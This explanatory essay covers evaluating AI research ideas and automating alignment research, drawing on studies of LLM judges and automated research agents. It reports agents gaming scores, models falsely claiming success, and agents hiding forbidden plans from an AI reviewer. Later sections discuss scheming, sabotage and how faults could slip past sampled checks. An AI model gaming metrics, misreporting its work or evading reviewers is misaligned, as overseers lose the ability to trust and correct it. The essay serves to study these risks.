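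Rewards based on experiments can be gamed too. While developing the training-speed problem, Si and colleagues several times found ideas that changed the model so it could see the words it was supposed to predict. They had to lock the scoring code to prevent this. They also warn that the best ideas may not work at a larger scale or on other data. The same caution applies to ideas that do well in pilot experiments.

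The compute required limits this approach to research with quick experiments. Testing each idea on the training-speed problem took up to 25 minutes on eight GPUs, so 68 rounds of 128 ideas could take about 29,000 GPU hours. A judge can read the same 8,704 ideas with a tiny fraction of that compute. For this reason, Si and colleagues had earlier suggested training a model to predict experimental results and using its predictions as the reward. That model would also be a judge, and a generator could learn to exploit its errors.

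### Do ideas trained on a judge fool people?

None of these studies shows that ideas trained to please a judge also deceive human experts. Showing that would require carrying out the ideas and finding that experts liked them more after training even though their results were no better. Salimi, Goel, Gu and their colleagues all asked people for their preferences but did not carry out the ideas.

The risk is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one. Experts in the Stanford study already overrated AI ideas, even though nobody had trained the generator to please a judge of research ideas. Salimi and Goel both found that training made ideas appeal more to experts but seem less feasible, and reviewers of written ideas tend to give feasibility little weight. Much of LLM judges' preferences also comes from human-written text, so detail that earns a high score from an LLM judge may impress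 people too.

On the other hand, a generator that really improved would also win more comparisons judged by people. The experts in both studies noticed that the plans had become less feasible, so the training had not hidden all the plans' faults from them. Goel and colleagues also showed experts only plans from before the graders' scores diverged, when there was the least reason to expect deception.

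In a direct test, experts would rate ideas a generator produced before and after training, and researchers would then carry out a random sample from each group without knowing which group each idea came from. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation in the results would take about 63 projects per group. At the rates Si and colleagues paid for their execution study, the 126 projects would cost roughly $335,000, excluding review. Goel and colleagues could run a much cheaper test by showing experts plans from step 100 and from well after step 120. If the experts preferred the later plans because of their superfluous detail, that would show that people can share the weakness the training exploited.

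## Will AI safety research depend on judgements that nobody can check?

For most of the research discussed so far, someone could eventually find out whether a proposal was good by carrying it out. This doesn't work for some questions in AI safety. A laboratory that wants to know whether its next system would deceive users or resist shutdown can't release it and wait, because the answer might come too late to prevent harm.

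AI laboratories hope to have AI systems do much of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, explains that they may have to, because human researchers are slow and scarce. If AI speeds up the development of more capable systems while safety work still depends on these researchers, they may run out of time. Handing the work over is safe only if somebody can tell good alignment research from bad.

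### Metrics, experiments and arguments

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, divides research by how people evaluate it.

| Kind of work | How people evaluate it | Example from alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | See whether a metric improves | Making a model cheat less often on tests |
| Normal science | Run experiments, test predictions, check the mathematics | Finding out which auditing methods reveal a model's hidden objective |
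| Conceptual research | Think and argue about it | Working out what threats a future system could pose |

Whether research counts as conceptual depends on how people can check it, not on how much insight it takes. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't class it as conceptual research because others could check its mathematics and test its predictions. Research on a question can also change category when new ways to check it become available. Researchers once had only arguments about whether a model might pretend to be aligned, but now they can run experiments to study this.

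Carlsmith thinks people judge normal science fairly well because experiments and mathematics expose mistakes. He is much less confident about conceptual research, since philosophers and people who study the distant future often disagree for decades with nothing to settle the matter. Much alignment research is already normal science, and experiments on AI models run faster than experiments on cells. He expects making superintelligence safe to require conceptual research too, but he is cautiously optimistic that building the first expert-level AI alignment researchers won't require major advances that nobody can test.

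Those AI researchers could then help to find better ways of judging conceptual work. In one experiment Carlsmith suggests, researchers would plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments, find people who can't spot them, and see whether those people can do so with an AI system's help. In another, developers would keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, and physicists who specialise in other areas would try to reach the same results with the model's help. Both experiments need somebody who already knows the right answer, so they can only suggest how well a method would work on questions that nobody has answered.

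### Errors that reviewers would miss

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute are more pessimistic in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They are concerned with what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and about which human judgement is systematically flawed. One of their examples is deciding which research directions are worth pursuing, so the problem includes choosing between AI systems' proposals.

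Another example is combining many findings into one estimate of how likely the next system is to be scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Suppose a laboratory starts with even odds and then receives ten papers, each reporting a result that is twice as likely if the system is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming rise to 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, and the estimated risk is about 0.1%. But if all ten rely on the same untested theory of how models behave, they may count as little more than one paper. The odds would then be only about 2 to 1, and the risk about 33%. A laboratory that treated these papers as independent would badly underestimate the risk, even if every paper were sound.

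Human researchers make such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems' errors to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice, a problem similar to over-optimising against a judge. AI systems also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the experiment's purpose to the model being tested. Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, and they can produce more work than anyone has time to read.

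In most sciences, later work eventually corrects errors of judgement, as it did with geologists' early rejection of continental drift. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't count on this, because a laboratory might release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error in its safety assessment. A reader of *Can we safely automate alignment research* on LessWrong similarly argues that the makers of more capable AI can ultimately check their progress against something objective, such as revenue, while alignment researchers have only human judgement, which may be faulty.

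There is direct evidence that models produce misleading work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29% of the time. But researchers caught these cases, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. They predict that people will fail to catch the important ones. That prediction is conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense, because nobody can test it yet on the systems it concerns.

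### Is checking easier than producing?

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, is the best-known defender of the more hopeful view. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), he argues that evaluating work is easier than producing it in many fields, including alignment research. If so, people could supervise AI systems that are better than them at producing research ideas.

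In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike acknowledges exceptions to the rule that checking work is easier than producing it. For example, writing your own handwritten signature is easier than telling whether a given scribble is yours. A listener objected that digital signatures work the other way, since anyone can verify one but only the holder of the secret key can produce it. Leike replied that the rule only needs to hold for the tasks we care about, and he claims that it holds for academic research.

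Evaluating a research proposal appears to be easier than writing one in the sense that it takes less time, but the evidence doesn't show that people do it more accurately. Reviewers in the Stanford study spent far less time on an idea than its writer had, but their scores had no detectable relation to how the idea later turned out. In TASTE, too, safety researchers agreed well only after all but the clearest cases were filtered out.

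Carlsmith supports Leike's side by arguing that anyone who believes people could solve the alignment problem without AI must also believe that people can recognise a solution. But he adds that we may need to check an AI system's work more thoroughly than a human colleague's, because we know less about what the system is trying to do. We usually have good reason to think that a colleague is trying to do honest work, and this makes up for some of what we miss when we check it.

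Leike (2026) wrote in an April post on X that most alignment research "is not very crisp" and that evaluating it takes research taste. So he and Bowkis and colleagues agree about the present state of the field. They differ more on whether progress on the measurable problems will help with the others, and two studies from 2026 provide some evidence on that question.

### A strong model with a weak teacher

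Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set AI agents to work on a problem that resembles people supervising an AI system smarter than they are. A small, weak model labels examples, sometimes wrongly, and a larger model has to learn from those labels. The aim is for the larger model to do as well as if it had learned from correct labels. The measure of success is the share of the gap it closes:

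*performance gap recovered* = (*accuracy with the new method* − *weak model's accuracy*) / (*accuracy with correct labels* − *weak model's accuracy*)

For example, if the weak model is right 60% of the time and the larger model would reach 80% with correct labels, a method that reaches 70% scores 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a task about which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Their best score was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97. The agents' work cost about $18,000.

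The agents had some advantages in this comparison. The researchers were adapting earlier methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had several times as many working hours. The agents could also submit answers as often as they liked, so they could keep whichever answers happened to score well on the test data. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference between 0.23 and 0.97, but it makes the results on other tasks more informative.

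Those results were mixed. The team applied two of the agents' ideas to checking mathematics and computer code. The best idea worked on both, while the other worked only on mathematics. The team also tried one of the leading ideas, which had scored 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training software. The gain was half a point, which could be noise. Wen and colleagues suspect they applied the idea poorly, since they tried only one simple way of getting the model's own opinion. They also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models used to develop them.

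Even with a clear metric, the agents found ways to cheat that the researchers had not predicted. On the coding task, they ran the programs to see which ones worked, so they didn't need the weak model's labels. They also changed their answer to one question and resubmitted, since a higher score meant the new answer was correct. The team fixed some of these weaknesses, and the agents found others.

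Wen and colleagues report that understanding and verifying the agents' ideas took them far less time than inventing the ideas would have, which gives some support to Leike's view that checking is easier. But they already knew from the score which ideas were worth reading. The score was useful for this only because the team had the correct labels and hid them from the agents. When people supervise a system that knows more than they do, there may be no such labels.

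### Ten failures that already had benchmarks

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested the approach on ten known problems, including deception, inventing facts and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for ways to retrain a small model to behave better. Each attempt could use about half an hour of training on one GPU.

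Each problem had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the improvements. If a method closed 80% of the gap to a perfect score on one benchmark and 20% on another, the geometric mean would be √(0.8 × 0.2), or 40%. A method scored zero if it left even one benchmark unimproved, so the agents couldn't succeed by solving only an easy part of the problem. The team also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

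For all ten problems, the leading method beat the untreated model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In Petri, an automated audit in which an AI system puts a model through difficult conversations, the treated models did better on almost every problem. The methods were chosen without using the audit, so its results are good evidence that the agents had changed the models' behaviour and not just their test scores.

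For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the problems, spending up to eight hours on each. On each of the seven problems, the agents found a method that beat the best human one, after searching for 6.4 hours on average. On three of the problems, no human method both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact.

Chen and colleagues say that this is not a direct comparison, because the researchers never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 methods, while people proposed about four per problem. If the scores of human and AI methods followed the same bell curve, the best of 150 would still beat the best of four by about 1.6 standard deviations on average. The result shows what a laboratory can get from many cheap attempts (an agent costs about $4 an hour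 and a researcher $150), but it doesn't show that the agents have better ideas.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. After about 60 hours, its best attempt scored 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Here Sonnet 5 was directly trying to raise the audit score, so Petri no longer served as an independent check.

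### Who chose the problem and the measure?

In both studies, people chose the problem, the models and the measure of success. Chen and colleagues chose failures that were already well known and tested each benchmark before using it. The choice of benchmarks mattered because when they gave the agents only one to improve, the resulting method did not generalise. Somebody had to judge, without a score that could decide it, which collection of tests was broad enough to represent honesty or respect for privacy.

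Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some failures have no benchmark, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure, so the agents would have no score to improve. Other failures may appear only when a system has worked on its own for days, which makes each test slow. The risks of future systems, which most worry Bowkis and colleagues, may well fall into one of these groups.

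It is less clear how much human direction helps within a chosen problem. Wen and colleagues found that nine agents did better when each was assigned a different research direction to start from than when they all chose their own. The agents that chose their own soon crowded into a few approaches. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own, and found no difference. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either. Both kinds of run began with a review of the same human-written literature, so the test doesn't show that agents could do without human ideas.

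Wen and colleagues suggest that a search like theirs may need variety more than taste, because the score will pick out the good ideas. When they had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the agents did much worse. Many ideas that sounded principled didn't work, and agents committed to them wasted time. This was an early trial, but it fits the Stanford result that appealing proposals often disappoint.

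People at the laboratories still choose the overall direction of research. In September 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks lasting a few days, and that "people still set our research priorities". Anthropic said the same month that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to produce that figure, and leading a project is different from deciding which projects a company should pursue. Both statements are about AI research in general, not safety research in particular.

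Bowkis and colleagues expect this division of labour to change. In the early stage they describe, people set the targets and judge what the results mean. Later, AI systems would propose both new research directions and the metrics for judging them, while people would decide what to fund, much as a grant agency does. Grant reviewers are better at rejecting weak applications than at choosing among strong ones, and people in this role would also have to judge proposals by metrics that came from the AI systems making them. A flaw in such a metric would affect all the research that relied on it.

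### Wasted effort or deception?

Suppose an AI system proposes a test for hidden objectives in other models. Reviewers like the proposal, and a team spends three months on it before discovering that the test can't catch a model that recognises it as a test. The proposal could be worded identically whether the system had missed this weakness or deliberately hidden it from the reviewers.

Much of the evidence about disappointing AI ideas can be explained without assuming that the models intend to deceive. Models often fail to recognise an unsound plan, and training them on reviewers' approval can make their mistakes more persuasive.

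Agents sometimes try to mislead a reviewer. Chen and colleagues looked for cheating in all 1,601 agent attempts and confirmed it in 39. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight cases the agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI reviewer that had to approve it. One planned to build a benchmark's style of question into its training data and reasoned that it could "defend it as a generic pressure pattern" if it varied the wording. These eight cases are 0.5% of all attempts. The true rate could be higher, because Opus 4.8 both powered the agents and confirmed the suspected cases, so the checker may share the agents' blind spots.

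These eight agents were apparently trying to get a better score. Carlsmith distinguishes that from sabotage by comparing an employee who exaggerates to get a good performance review with one who wants the company to fail. A saboteur would try to stay hidden for longer, and even when confessing would earn a reward. In 2025, Carlsmith thought the models of the time were quite unlikely to be scheming.

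Researchers could use several tests to tell these explanations apart. The table shows roughly what each explanation predicts.

| Test | Honest mistake | Deception for a better score | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the same model, in a new session, to find the proposal's faults | Misses them | Finds them | Finds them or pretends not to |
| Tell the model which part of a proposal reviewers won't check | Faults stay where they were | Faults move to that part | Faults move to that part |
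| Give the highest score for admitting faults | Admits only the faults it can see | Admits them | Still hides the important ones |
| Compare faults across many topics | Found on any topic | Found wherever they raise the score | Concentrated where they weaken checks on AI systems |

A model might overlook a fault while writing and notice it on a second reading, as people do, so its finding the fault in a new session doesn't prove deception. Telling the model which part of a proposal reviewers won't check is more informative, because the rate of honest mistakes shouldn't depend on whether reviewers will check. If faults in that part rose from 20% of proposals to 35%, researchers would need about 135 proposals in each group to have a good chance of detecting the change. A model might also just take less care over a part that nobody will read, so researchers would have to check whether it had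 described that part falsely or only in too little detail.

The model's written reasoning is currently the most direct evidence, and Chen and colleagues found the plans there, but it may not stay reliable. Carlsmith cites an experiment in which developers trained a model not to express bad intentions in its reasoning. The model stopped expressing them but kept cheating.

The explanation for the faults also determines how a laboratory should check its proposals. If the faults are honest mistakes, a random sample will show roughly how much effort they will waste. But a saboteur could write sound proposals on almost every topic and put its faults only in the few that decide whether a system is safe to release. If those few made up 1% of all proposals, a random sample of 50 would miss all of them about 60% of the time.
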